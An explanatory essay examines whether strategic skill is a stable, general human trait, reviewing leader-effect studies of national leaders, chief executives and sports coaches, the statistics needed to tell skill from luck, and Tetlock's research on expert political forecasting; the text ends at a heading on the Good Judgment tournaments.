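# Is real-world strategic skill a measurable general trait in humans?

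## What strategic skill means, and what would make it a general trait

Strategic skill is the ability to choose and adjust long-term plans that succeed in an uncertain world where other people have their own plans. People credit it to certain heads of government, company founders and generals, usually after they have succeeded. It is harder to say whether it is a trait, meaning a stable difference between people that shows up repeatedly in what they do, because winners may also have had luck, good staff or weak opponents. People argued about this before there was any data on it. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) contrasts Thomas Carlyle, who saw history as the biography of great men, with Karl Marx, who held that social and economic forces leave any one leader little room to choose.

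The answer matters to boards, political parties and armies, which would like to pick good strategists in advance. It also matters to some writers on AI risk, who want to use human strategists as a benchmark for AI. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for AI agents that beat the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, though it acknowledges that such skill "isn't a single capability".

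### Strategy, leadership and management

Strategy is choosing what to do, leadership is getting others to do it, and management is running what already exists. Senior jobs mix all three, and business writers divide them differently. Kotter's *What Leaders Really Do* (1990) uses only two categories. Management copes with complexity through budgets, staffing and monitoring, while leadership copes with change by setting a direction, aligning people behind it and keeping them motivated. Setting a direction is strategy, so Kotter makes strategy part of leadership. To find out whether strategic skill is a trait, researchers have to separate it from the rest of leadership, because a person may be good at choosing plans and bad at inspiring people, or the reverse.

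One of Kotter's own cases shows the difficulty. Jan Carlzon, as chief executive of the airline SAS, set out to make it the best in the world for frequent business travellers. Everyone in the industry already knew that such passengers fly more consistently and generally pay higher fares. By Kotter's account, SAS was the first to combine these ideas and commit to them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that Carlzon saw further than rival executives, though it better supports the claim that he could get an organisation to act.

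Researchers often measure one of these activities, and readers then cite the result as evidence about another. A leader effect, the part of the variation in an organisation's results that comes from differences between its leaders, combines strategy, leadership and management. A forecasting score measures only one part of strategy, judging what is likely to happen. Subordinates' ratings of a boss reflect leadership more than strategy or management.

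### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says that strategic skill is real may be making a modest claim or a very bold one.

The modest claim is that some people repeatedly do better than chance. To test it, a researcher ranks people on one period and looks at how they do in the next. The second period is needed because some people will do well in the first by luck. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and that person's expected score on the next ten is five. A lead that persists would be evidence of skill. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023), in *Good judgment*, point to such a lead among the "superforecasters", roughly the top 2% of thousands of entrants in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The superforecasters grew more accurate with practice, whereas lucky guessers would have slipped back towards the average.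 The claim would fail if, over enough people and decisions, the leaders of one period did no better than anyone else in the next.

Portability is the stronger claim that a person's advantage moves with them to a new post in the same field, so testing it means studying people who change posts. In China, city leaders move regularly, and one person may run several cities in a career. Yao and Zhang used those moves to look for leaders' effects on local growth, and Berry and Fowler describe the results as mixed, depending on the statistical test. Employers tend to hire people after a good run that was partly luck, so we should expect some decline after a move even if skill is fully portable. Comparing movers with better and worse records is more informative. If better records don't predict better performance at the new post, that is evidence against portability.

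The strongest claim is that strategic skill transfers, meaning that the same people do well in different kinds of strategic work, such as commanding troops, running a company and negotiating a treaty. Positive correlations between performance in these fields across a broad group of people would support this claim. Correlations near zero would count against it, provided that the scores were good enough to reveal a relationship. If the correlations were positive but disappeared among people of equal intelligence, the general trait would be intelligence rather than a separate strategic skill.

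### How an outcome divides up

A simple model keeps these claims apart:

outcome = situation + person + fit between person and situation + chance

Suppose a company's profits grow by 12% in a year. An industry boom might account for 7 percentage points, the chief executive's general ability for 2, her long experience at the firm for 1, and good luck for 2. She then moves to a firm in an industry growing at 3%. She loses the advantage of knowing her old firm and can expect no contribution from luck, so only her general ability adds to the industry's growth. Profits at the new firm grow by 5%, and commentators say she has lost her touch, although her general ability has not changed.

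Repeated success requires only that the combined effect of the person and their fit with the post be sizeable. Portability requires the person's own effect to be sizeable, and transfer requires that effect to stay as large when the kind of work changes. Nobody can separate person from fit while someone stays in one post. Lou Gerstner had spent five years as a consultant to the travel and card division of American Express before becoming its president in 1979. Kotter reports that the division's net income rose by 500% between 1978 and 1987. Gerstner's knowledge of that business must have helped, but no study of the division alone could separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of a talent that would have worked anywhere.

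### Measuring the parts

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the values' squared distances from their mean. Four firms that grow by 3, 3, 7 and 7% have a mean of 5%, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances of independent causes add up, so we can calculate the share of the variance in outcomes that each cause accounts for. If growth across many firms has a standard deviation of 10 points, its variance is 100. If differences between chief executives would by themselves produce a standard deviation of 3 points, they contribute a variance of 9, and their share is 9%.

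A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four managers finish first, second, third and fourth in one year, and second, first, fourth and third in the next, their rankings in the two years have a correlation of 0.6. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the two sets have in common, here 36%. The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of about 20 subtests meant to capture what IQ tests miss, correlates at 0.695 with a composite score much like IQ. The two scores therefore share 48% of their variance, which is one reason Yagudin and colleagues doubt the test's practical interest.

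Reliability is how closely a person's score would repeat on a second measurement, from 0 (all chance) to 1 (no chance). Yagudin and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.6 for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. At that level, someone who scores 10 points above the average should score about 6 above it on a second sitting. Low reliability also weakens a test's correlations with other measures. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.5, and the test of each has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.3 (0.5 times the square root of 0.6 × 0.6). A leader's record may rest on only a few large decisions. Reliability rises as outcomes accumulate, but a weak correlation between two short records is only weak evidence against transfer.

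Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people already selected for the trait. *Restricted Range*, a teaching page on statistics, gives the example of 147 workers whose grip strength correlated at 0.63 with a second measurement. Among the 73 with the strongest grip, the correlation was 0.47. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people admitted.

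Selection can even reverse a relationship. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* gives an example of 1,000 applicants and two unrelated abilities. Among the 200 applicants admitted for having the highest combined scores, the two abilities correlate at −0.71, because anyone admitted with little of one must have plenty of the other. Similarly, if voters choose politicians for foresight and charm together, far-sighted office-holders will tend to be less charming, even if the two traits are unrelated in the wider population. Researchers studying office-holders could easily mistake this for proof that strategic abilities are not positively correlated.

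The most direct way to avoid the effects of selection is to admit everyone. During the Second World War, the US military sent 1,143 enlistees to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests, according to an article from SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Nobody is likely to put people in charge of armies or large companies this way, so researchers use a statistical correction instead. It compares the spread of scores among the people selected with the spread in the population they came from. If selection has halved the standard deviation, the correction roughly doubles a small correlation. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cautions that few of the original studies report the figures this requires, and that the right reference population is everyone who applied for the job. That population is hard to define for a head of government.

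### The general factor

Intelligence is the best-known example of a general trait. Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in different subjects and found that every pair correlated positively, from 0.40 between music and telling pitches apart to 0.83 between classics and French. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that researchers have since replicated this pattern across contexts, cultures and populations. From such correlations, researchers can extract a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that this factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

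Abilities need not correlate with one another. Anyone can add up scores for singing, sprinting and knowledge of tax law and rank people by the total, and the ranking might be highly repeatable. But if the three abilities were unrelated, a person's singing would not predict their sprinting, and the total would not help predict a fourth, untested ability. With ten uncorrelated tests, the best single weighted total captures only 10% of the variance. If every pair correlated at 0.5, it would capture 55%. Anyone can therefore build an index of strategic skill, but only data on correlations could show that the index reflects a general factor.

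Even then, the factor might not be a cause. Readings from mediocre thermometers agree because temperature drives them all, whereas an economic index summarises the performance of many companies. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison and points out that positive correlations among mental tests could reflect a common cause or only a summary. Without a common cause, tests may correlate because any two draw on some of the same basic processes, or because abilities help one another to grow, as vocabulary and reasoning seem to. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better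 gained more vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities help each other fitted the changes better than a model with one common cause.

The same ambiguity would arise for strategy. If forecasting, negotiation and long-range planning were correlated, the cause might be a distinct strategic talent, ordinary intelligence, or careers that train all three. An employer could use the correlation in any of these cases, but only a distinct talent would justify talk of a gift for strategy. Yagudin and colleagues cite one small clue about generality, a correlation of about 0.39 between how well people's confidence matches their accuracy within their own specialty and how well it does outside it. The two measures therefore share only about 15% of their variance, and they cover just one ingredient of strategy.

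### What a small leader effect means

A leader effect measures differences among the people who actually held the post. Suppose that any of five finalists for a job would add between 9 and 11 points to a firm's growth, while a person picked at random would add nothing. The standard deviation among the finalists would be below 1 point. A study of firms run by such people would detect hardly any leader effect, although each of them adds about 10 points. Berry and Fowler acknowledge that their method has this limit. Elections or rigorous hiring may select only good leaders, so failing to find differences among them does not imply that a random replacement would do as well. They also mention Plato, who wanted a system of education and selection under which any ruler could be replaced by another who would make similar decisions. If it had worked, the leader effect would have been close to zero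 even though the state depended heavily on the quality of its rulers.

The share of variance also depends on everything else that affects the outcome. If differences among chief executives contribute a variance of 9 to annual growth, they account for 9% when the total is 100. In a calmer industry, where all other causes contribute only 16, the same executives would account for 36%. A 9% share can still mean a lot of money. In this example, an executive one standard deviation above the average would add 3 percentage points of growth a year, and a firm that grows at 8% is about a third larger after ten years than one that grows at 5%.

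A large leader effect would not establish strategic skill. Leaders may differ because a few are disastrous, because they want different things, or because some are better managers, and Berry and Fowler's test is designed to work without identifying which leaders are better. The selection problem also remains when measuring the skill directly. If the people in a job are all about equally good, even an excellent test of skill can predict few differences among them, and its value would show only in a wider group that includes people who never got the job.

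## Telling skill from luck in a leader's record

If every battle were a coin toss, 1 in 32 commanders would win their first five. In a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asks Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals are great. Groves says about three in a hundred, and defines a great general as one who has won five major battles in a row. Fermi points out that coin tosses would produce the same proportion. The exchange may never have happened. *Theory of aces* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2006) cites a 1986 book by the management writer W. Edwards Deming for it. Hunter writes in *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* that Deming was quoting the military historian John Keegan, and the quoted passage presents it only as "a story".

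Fermi's arithmetic shows that luck could produce that many great generals, but it doesn't show that luck did. Suppose that half of all commanders win 70% of their battles and the other half win 30%. About 8.5% of them would then win five in a row, which is easy to distinguish from the 3.1% expected from luck alone. But if the win rates were 55% and 45%, the figure would be 3.4%, and distinguishing that from luck would require the records of thousands of generals.

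Simkin and Roychowdhury did this kind of counting for 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, who had 6,759 credited victories and 810 recorded defeats in total. The pilots lost about 11% of these engagements. At that rate, the chance of winning 80 in a row, as Manfred von Richthofen did, is about 1 in 8,500, but with so many pilots there was a 29% chance that at least one would do it. Pilots did differ, since they lost 25% of first engagements, 7% of fifth ones and only about 3% after the tenth or so. Either the weaker pilots had dropped out by then or the survivors had learned. From these rates, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that Richthofen was probably in the top 27% for skill and perhaps no higher. They conclude that the top scores were mostly luck, which is fair as a comparison among the good pilots but understates the gap between them and the beginners who died in their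 first fight.

### How long a record needs to be

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a record from the number of outcomes in it. Let *p* be the share of variance in a single outcome that comes from lasting differences between leaders. Averaging *n* outcomes leaves those differences as they were and divides the variance due to luck by *n*. The reliability of the average is therefore *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*), which simplifies to:

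reliability = *np* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*)

If leaders account for 5% of the variance in each outcome, the reliability of a leader's record is about 0.21 after 5 outcomes, 0.51 after 20, and 0.86 after 121. Few generals fight 20 major battles, and hardly any head of government serves for 20 years.

The formula also assumes that luck in one outcome is unrelated to luck in the next. In economies the two are often related, because booms and slumps last for several years, so eight consecutive years of growth contain less information about a president than eight independent results would. Waiting a whole decade also helps less than one might hope. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* puts the average correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next at only 0.3.

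### Why simple regressions overstate leader effects

The obvious way to measure leader effects is to collect yearly results for many countries or firms, average them for each leader, and see what share of the variance those averages account for. Statisticians call this share r². It equals 1 minus the unexplained share, which is the sum of the squared differences between each result and its own leader's average, divided by the sum of the squared differences between each result and the overall average.

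Part of any r² comes from overfitting. An average tends to lie close to the numbers it is calculated from, and the average for a leader who served one year matches that year's result exactly. If five leaders who make no difference divide up 20 years of random results, their averages will still account for about 21% of the variance. The adjusted r² corrects for this fairly well.

Adjusting for overfitting does not remove trends that outlast leaders. A city whose main industry grows for 15 years will have two or three mayors with excellent records, regardless of their skill. Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of mayors in large US cities, so that each mayor's name was attached to an arbitrary run of years. The shuffled mayors still accounted for 61% of the variance in employment growth, or 53% after the adjustment for overfitting. Removing lasting differences between cities lowered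 these figures to 34% and 21%. A researcher who found similar figures for real mayors might well conclude that mayors matter a great deal.

### A test that shuffles leaders

Berry and Fowler's solution is to use the shuffled data as the standard of comparison. Their test has four steps:

1. Calculate r² for the leaders in the years when they really served.
2. Within each country, city, firm or team, put the leaders in a random order, keeping each term in one piece and at its real length. The results stay in the years where they occurred.
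3. Calculate r² again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often it gives a higher r² than the real order.

The p-value is the last count divided by the total number of shuffles. If leaders made no difference, a p-value below 0.05 would turn up about one time in twenty. Overfitting and trends raise r² as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, because the number and length of the terms are the same. Leader effects raise r² more in the real data, because only the real terms begin and end when the leader changes. The shuffle has to keep each term in one piece for trends to affect both sets of data equally. Yao and Zhang's study of Chinese city leaders shuffled individual years, which breaks up the terms, so trends no longer raise r² in the shuffled data as they do in the real data.

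The smallest possible example has two leaders and three years. Suppose leader A serves for the first two years, leader B serves for the third, and growth is 4%, 5% and 1%. A's average is 4.5%, both of her years are close to it, and r² is 0.94. The only other order puts B first, which gives A the years with 5% and 1% growth. Her average is then 3%, neither year is close to it, and r² falls to 0.08. The real order fits better, as it should if A is the better leader. But with only two possible orders, the real one would fit better half the time by luck, so the test needs many leaders or many countries before it can reject chance as the explanation.

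The example also shows two limits of the test. If A and B had each served two years out of four, swapping them would leave r² unchanged, so the method works only for leaders whose terms differ in length. And if A's decisions took a year to work, their effects would fall partly in B's term. Berry and Fowler assume that leaders affect results only while they are in office, although a researcher could rerun the test with a delay. That assumption is a serious limitation for measuring strategic skill, since a long-term plan may succeed after the leader who made it has left.

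Dismissing leaders for bad results can also bias the test, as Berry and Fowler show. Suppose that leaders make no difference, but voters remove anyone whose first term goes badly and let the others serve a second. The test then produces more false positives than it should when good results are common, and fewer when they are rare. In practice the bias seems small. A year of growth one standard deviation above normal lowers a national leader's chance of leaving office the next year by only 2.4 percentage points, from about 19%. When Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who made no difference but lost their posts at realistic rates, the test gave false positives in 3 to 8.5% of the simulations, depending on the setting, compared with an ideal rate of 5%.

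### Results for politicians, chief executives and coaches

Berry and Fowler applied the same test to national leaders from 1876 to 2010, US governors and mayors, chief executives of nearly 600 large US companies, and coaches in six American sports competitions.

| Leaders | Outcome | p-value | Reported share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all | Economic growth | 0.003 | 24% |
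| Countries always autocratic | Economic growth | 0.053 | 23% |
| Countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 0.006 | 26% |
| Countries always democratic | Economic growth | 0.506 | 0% |
| US governors | Income | 0.239 | 16% |
| US governors | Employment | 0.998 | 0% |
| US governors | State revenue | below 0.001 | 30% or more |
| US governors | State spending | 0.069 | 20% |
| US governors | Federal aid | 0.040 | 18% |
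| US governors | Property crime | 0.038 | 18% |
| US governors | Violent crime | 0.084 | 18% |
| US mayors | Six outcomes | 0.43 to 0.83 | 0 to 7% |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 0.030 | 22% |
| Chief executives | Eight other outcomes | 0.060 to 0.734 | 0% for six, 30% or more for two |
| Baseball managers | Wins | below 0.001 | 25% |
| Professional football coaches | Wins | 0.015 | 21% |
| College football coaches | Wins | below 0.001 | 26% |
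| Professional basketball coaches | Wins | below 0.001 | 30% or more |
| College basketball coaches | Wins | below 0.001 | 25% |
| Ice hockey coaches | Wins | 0.004 | 26% |

The result for national leaders is unlikely to be luck, since only 3 of 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the real order. Most of the evidence comes from the 89 countries that moved between autocracy and democracy. The effect there may not be due to the leaders themselves, because a change of leader may coincide with a change of regime, and the new rules could have affected growth whoever was in charge.

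Governors seem to differ in their effects on state revenue and crime, but not in their effects on income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed the results. But some governors want higher taxes and others want lower ones, so a difference in revenue may reflect their aims rather than their ability. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome studied, including crime, even in cities where they have more independent authority.

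Berry and Fowler found no significant effect of chief executives on eight of the nine outcomes. The exception was how much cash a firm holds, which reflects policy more than performance. That result could also be a fluke, because nine independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 37% chance of producing at least one. Other studies of chief executives, which use regressions, typically report large effects. A lack of data doesn't easily explain the difference, because Berry and Fowler had more statistical power for chief executives than for national leaders. They could still have missed an effect of a few percent.

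### What a 24% share means

The shares in the table come from simulations. Berry and Fowler created artificial results with leader effects of known size, from 0 to 30%, and recorded how far the unshuffled r² exceeded the average shuffled r² at each size. They then found the effect size whose gap matched the one in the actual data. For national leaders the gap was 0.031 (0.275 against 0.244), which corresponds to 24%. The simulations stop at 30%, so an entry of 30% could stand for a much larger effect. The two chief executive outcomes at this limit, interest coverage and administrative costs, have p-values above 0.05, so we can learn little from the size of their estimates.

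There is also a problem with how Berry and Fowler convert shares into growth rates. Growth within countries has a standard deviation of 6.0 points a year. They multiply this by 24.2% and conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points. If the 24.2% is a share of variance, they should multiply by its square root instead, which is 0.49 and gives about 2.9 points.

The paper's description of its simulations suggests a third answer. In the simulations, luck has a standard deviation of 1 and leaders have a standard deviation of one-ninth, and the paper describes leaders as explaining a tenth of the variation. One-ninth is a tenth of the sum of the two standard deviations, but these leaders would account for only 1.2% of the variance. If the reported shares are also fractions of summed standard deviations, a share of 24% means about 9% of the variance, and a leader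 one standard deviation above average adds about 1.8 points of growth.

The published estimates suggest that the description is correct, although it could be a slip, since a leader *variance* of one-ninth would give exactly a tenth of the total. If the reported percentages were shares of variance, the gap in r² should be 1.5 times as wide at 30% as at 20%, because it should grow in proportion to the leaders' share. A straight-line extrapolation of the results for national leaders gives a gap of about 0.019 at 20% and 0.049 at 30%, which is 2.6 times as wide and almost exactly what the scale based on standard deviations predicts. The reported shares are therefore probably too high as shares of variance: 20% would be about 6%, and 30% about 16%. This conversion doesn't affect the p-values or the conclusion that national leaders and coaches differ.

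### When leaders die in office

A more direct approach is to look for changes of leader unrelated to the economy. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. Of the 77 who died of natural causes or in accidents, 57 had enough growth data around the death to be useful.

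For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always changes somewhat from one five-year period to the next, but if leaders matter, it should change more when the leader has changed, for the better in some countries and for the worse in others. The variance of the changes around leaders' deaths was 31% higher than normal.

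This excess gives an estimate of how much leaders differ. Let *T* be the length of each period in years, *s* the standard deviation of annual growth due to luck, and *d* the standard deviation of leaders' effects. Luck alone gives the change in average growth between two periods a variance of 2*s*²/*T*. A change between two unrelated leaders adds 2*d*², which raises the variance by a fraction *Td*²/*s*². With *T* = 5 and *s* = 6 points, an excess of 31% implies that *d* is about 1.5 points of growth a year. Jones and Olken's figure is 1.47. If a country's successive leaders tend to resemble each other, possible leaders differ by more than this.

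In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel and 2.4% after he died in 1986. His successor turned to free markets and made peace with the insurgents. Jones and Olken present such cases as illustrations, and in many of the 57 cases growth changed little. The statistical result is more persuasive. It holds with periods of three or seven years, and it disappears if the dates of the deaths are moved five or six years earlier. Growth beforehand also doesn't predict when a leader will die.

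Berry and Fowler object that a sudden death may disrupt the economy even if all leaders are equally good. In their simulations, such disruption often produced false evidence of leader effects in a test similar to Jones and Olken's. But the simulated test compared one year with the next, whereas Jones and Olken compare longer periods, and their result holds when they also leave out the first two years under the new leader. Disruption should also lower growth on average, but in the 57 cases the average change was only −0.1 points, and growth rose slightly after the deaths of autocrats. So disruption probably doesn't explain much of the result.

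### Which leaders were good?

Even if national leaders differ by 1.5 points of growth, we may not be able to tell the good ones from the bad. Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to in *Leader Value Added*, using a method for rating schoolteachers from their pupils' test scores. After removing regional and worldwide movements, they treat a country's growth in a given year as the sum of a leader's effect, a lasting country effect and luck.

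They first tested the obvious measure, average growth during a leader's tenure, on simulated data in which they knew every leader's true effect. The simulation used real terms of office and set the standard deviation of leader effects at 1.5 points, country effects at 1 point and luck at 5 points. The average had a typical error of 3.22 points, compared with only 1.5 points for assuming that every leader was the same. So a voter who ignored a leader's growth record would have judged more accurately than one who took it at face value. When one leader's average was a point higher than another's, the true difference was only 0.18 points on average.

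A better method is to shrink each average towards zero according to how unreliable it is. Leaving aside differences between countries, Easterly and Pennings multiply the average by

*L*² / (*L*² + *N*²/*T*)

where *L* is the standard deviation of leader effects, *N* that of luck, and *T* the number of years in office. This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. With their values, leaders account for about 8% of the variance in a single year. A record of six years has a reliability of 0.35, and it would take about 44 years to reach 0.8. The full method, which also compares leaders with others from the same country, reduces the typical error to 1.28 points. That is only a little better than assuming that all leaders are equal, even though the simulation gives the method every advantage.

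In real data from 1951 to 2014, Easterly and Pennings estimate that leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.33 points. This is close to Jones and Olken's figure and fits the lower readings of Berry and Fowler's result much better than 2.9. Leader effects account for about 8% of the variance in annual growth. But of 646 leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had an estimated effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero, 26 positive and 18 negative. So few stand out because luck in the growth figures has a standard deviation of 5 points. If it were 1 point, about 40% of leaders would stand out.

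Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks first, with an estimated contribution of 3.25 percentage points of growth a year, and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore is also on the list. Deng Xiaoping is not, because Chinese growth was erratic and most other Chinese leaders also presided over rapid growth. Richard Nixon and Dwight Eisenhower are among the worst, partly because Easterly and Pennings group the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time. Only 15 of the 44 leaders were among the 25 highest or 25 lowest by average growth.

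Deng's case casts doubt on the method as well as on his reputation. If his reforms also raised growth under his successors, he looks ordinary compared with them. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders who permanently changed their countries, as the most successful strategists would be expected to do. In the published version, *Leader value added* (2025), they use a more robust measure of uncertainty and again find that few leaders stand out.

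### The disagreement about democracies

Jones and Olken found that autocrats had large effects on growth, about 2.1 points per standard deviation of leader quality. The effects were especially strong where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. They found no detectable effect in democracies, and neither did Berry and Fowler, who used a different test. Easterly and Pennings disagree, estimating a standard deviation of 1.04 points among leaders of established democracies and 1.35 among other leaders, a difference that is not statistically significant.

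Part of the dispute is over whether to measure leaders' effects in percentage points of growth or as a share of its variance. Growth is much steadier in established democracies, where the standard deviation due to luck is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 elsewhere. By Easterly and Pennings's figures, leaders account for about 13% of the variance in democracies and 7% in other countries. Autocrats may therefore change growth by more percentage points, even though democratic leaders account for a larger share of a smaller total variance. This is also why democratic leaders are well represented among the 44 leaders who stand out.

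The designs also differ in what they can detect, and either could miss a modest effect. Jones and Olken compare each leader who died with the next one. When a president or prime minister dies, the successor is often a deputy or party colleague, and comparing two similar people would miss larger differences between parties. Few democratic leaders have died in office, too. Berry and Fowler use every change of leader, but their method depends on terms of unequal length, and regular elections tend to make terms equally long.

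Easterly and Pennings can detect smaller differences because they rely on stronger assumptions. They infer leader effects from how much more similar a country's growth is across years under the same leader than across years under different leaders. This works if luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. But Berry and Fowler find that, in democracies, a year of growth one point above normal tends to be followed by one about a third of a point above normal. Years under the same leader are closer together in time, so a boom that lasts three or four years will look partly like a leader effect. Easterly and Pennings remove regional business cycles, but that corrects only part of the problem.

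An effect of around 1 point in democracies is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. The true effect could be close to zero if elections produce leaders of similar quality, or if parliaments and courts keep them from acting very differently.

### Why coaches show clearer effects

Leader effects are easier to find when leaders have more direct control over the outcome. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied Berry and Fowler's test to pre-modern rulers. They found no evidence that European and English monarchs and ministers had a substantial effect on economic growth, but robust evidence that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders, especially in defence. The difference is plausible because an emperor could move legions to a threatened frontier, while a medieval king had few ways to increase harvests.

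Coaches are even closer to their results, because they choose who plays and how, and they learn within hours whether it worked. In *How Much Do Coaches Matter*, Berry and Fowler found effects in every sport they studied, whereas earlier sports research had generally concluded that coaches don't matter. The shares attributed to coaches are mostly between 20 and 30%, though the same doubt about scale applies here as to the figures for national leaders.

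Having many games makes it much easier to tell a manager's skill from luck. Even if a baseball manager accounted for only 1% of the variance in a single game, a regular season of 162 games would have a reliability of about 0.62, provided that the games were independent. At Easterly and Pennings's figure of 8% of the variance in a single year, a president's eight years in office would have a reliability of only 0.42. Researchers can also compare games much more cleanly, because they can adjust for the strength of the opponent and for playing at home, whereas a finance ministry has no equivalent list of opponents.

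Coaches also have one main goal, winning, and everyone agrees on how to measure it. A prime minister may accept slower growth to lower inflation or fight a war, so slow growth would be weak evidence of low skill. Researchers can run into the same problem in sport when they measure anything other than winning. College basketball coaches, for example, affect points scored and points conceded more than the margin between them. Berry and Fowler looked at the total points in a game and attributed this to style, since some coaches prefer a fast game and others a slow one.

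Some other patterns look more like strategy. Baseball managers affect runs conceded more than runs scored, and Berry and Fowler suggest that this is because defence involves harder choices, such as when to replace a tiring pitcher. But managers showed little sign of saving their best pitchers for games where the result was still in doubt. Football coaches differed in how well they prevented fumbles and penalties but hardly at all in how often their teams passed the ball. Preventing fumbles is a matter of training and discipline, so much of what makes a coach effective may be management rather than strategy.

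It takes years to identify a good coach. Bill Belichick coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons up to 2016, and his teams were 18 percentage points more likely to win a game than an average coach's would have been. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 football leagues in which coaches made no difference, and a coach matched his record over that many seasons in only five of them. That all but rules out luck, though it can't separate Belichick's effect from that of Tom Brady, his quarterback for most of those years. George Seifert had the best first two seasons of any coach and won the Super Bowl in one of them, but in 57% of the simulated leagues some coach did better by luck alone. Seifert won another Super Bowl with the same team, then had three poor seasons at a different one and lost his job. No coach in the league's history had a record that was statistically distinguishable from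 luck until his fifth season, and a US presidential term lasts only four years.

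## Forecasting political events

Political forecasters build a track record much faster than presidents do. They can answer more than a hundred questions in two years and soon learn which answers were right. Forecasting is only one part of strategy, but it is the part where researchers can most easily tell skill from luck.

### Tetlock's study of experts

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began recruiting professional analysts of political and economic trends to make predictions. He published the results nearly 20 years later in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* gives 28,000, while a review of *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. The largest number probably counts every probability separately, since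 each question typically had three possible outcomes and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

In the method described in *Expert Political Judgment*, an expert rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. For example, an expert might give a 2 to economic growth below 1.75%, a 5 to growth between 1.75 and 3.25%, and a 3 to growth above 3.25%, meaning probabilities of 20, 50 and 30%. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Someone who always quotes the historical frequency of coups can have excellent calibration and no discrimination.

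The experts did badly on some measures. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, experts had trouble beating people who were experts in other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that things would keep changing as often as they had in the past. Tetlock and his colleagues deny that the study showed the average expert to be about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which is how people often sum it up. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that other people did worse than the experts.

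Some experts forecast better than others, and how they thought seemed to matter. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and explain as much as they can with it, and foxes, who know many small things and improvise. Foxes forecast more accurately and were less overconfident. Hedgehogs tend to have a high need for closure: they dislike ambiguity and want to reach conclusions quickly. Experts with this trait were especially likely to overrate their accuracy on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

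The study probably understates how well the experts could have forecast. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so their forecasts couldn't help or hurt their reputations. There was no competition or training, and many questions were about events years away.

### How the Brier score works

Later studies mostly use the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. In the version that the Good Judgment researchers use, the errors for all the possible answers are added together:

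Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score treats the outcome as 1 for the answer that comes true and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a 75% chance and "no" a 25% chance, and the answer is yes. The score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125. If the answer is no, the score is 1.125. The scale runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. For yes-or-no questions, some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

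Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely, and says so, has an expected score of 0.375. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she will score 0.02 when she is right and 1.62 when she is wrong, so her expected score rises to 0.42.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

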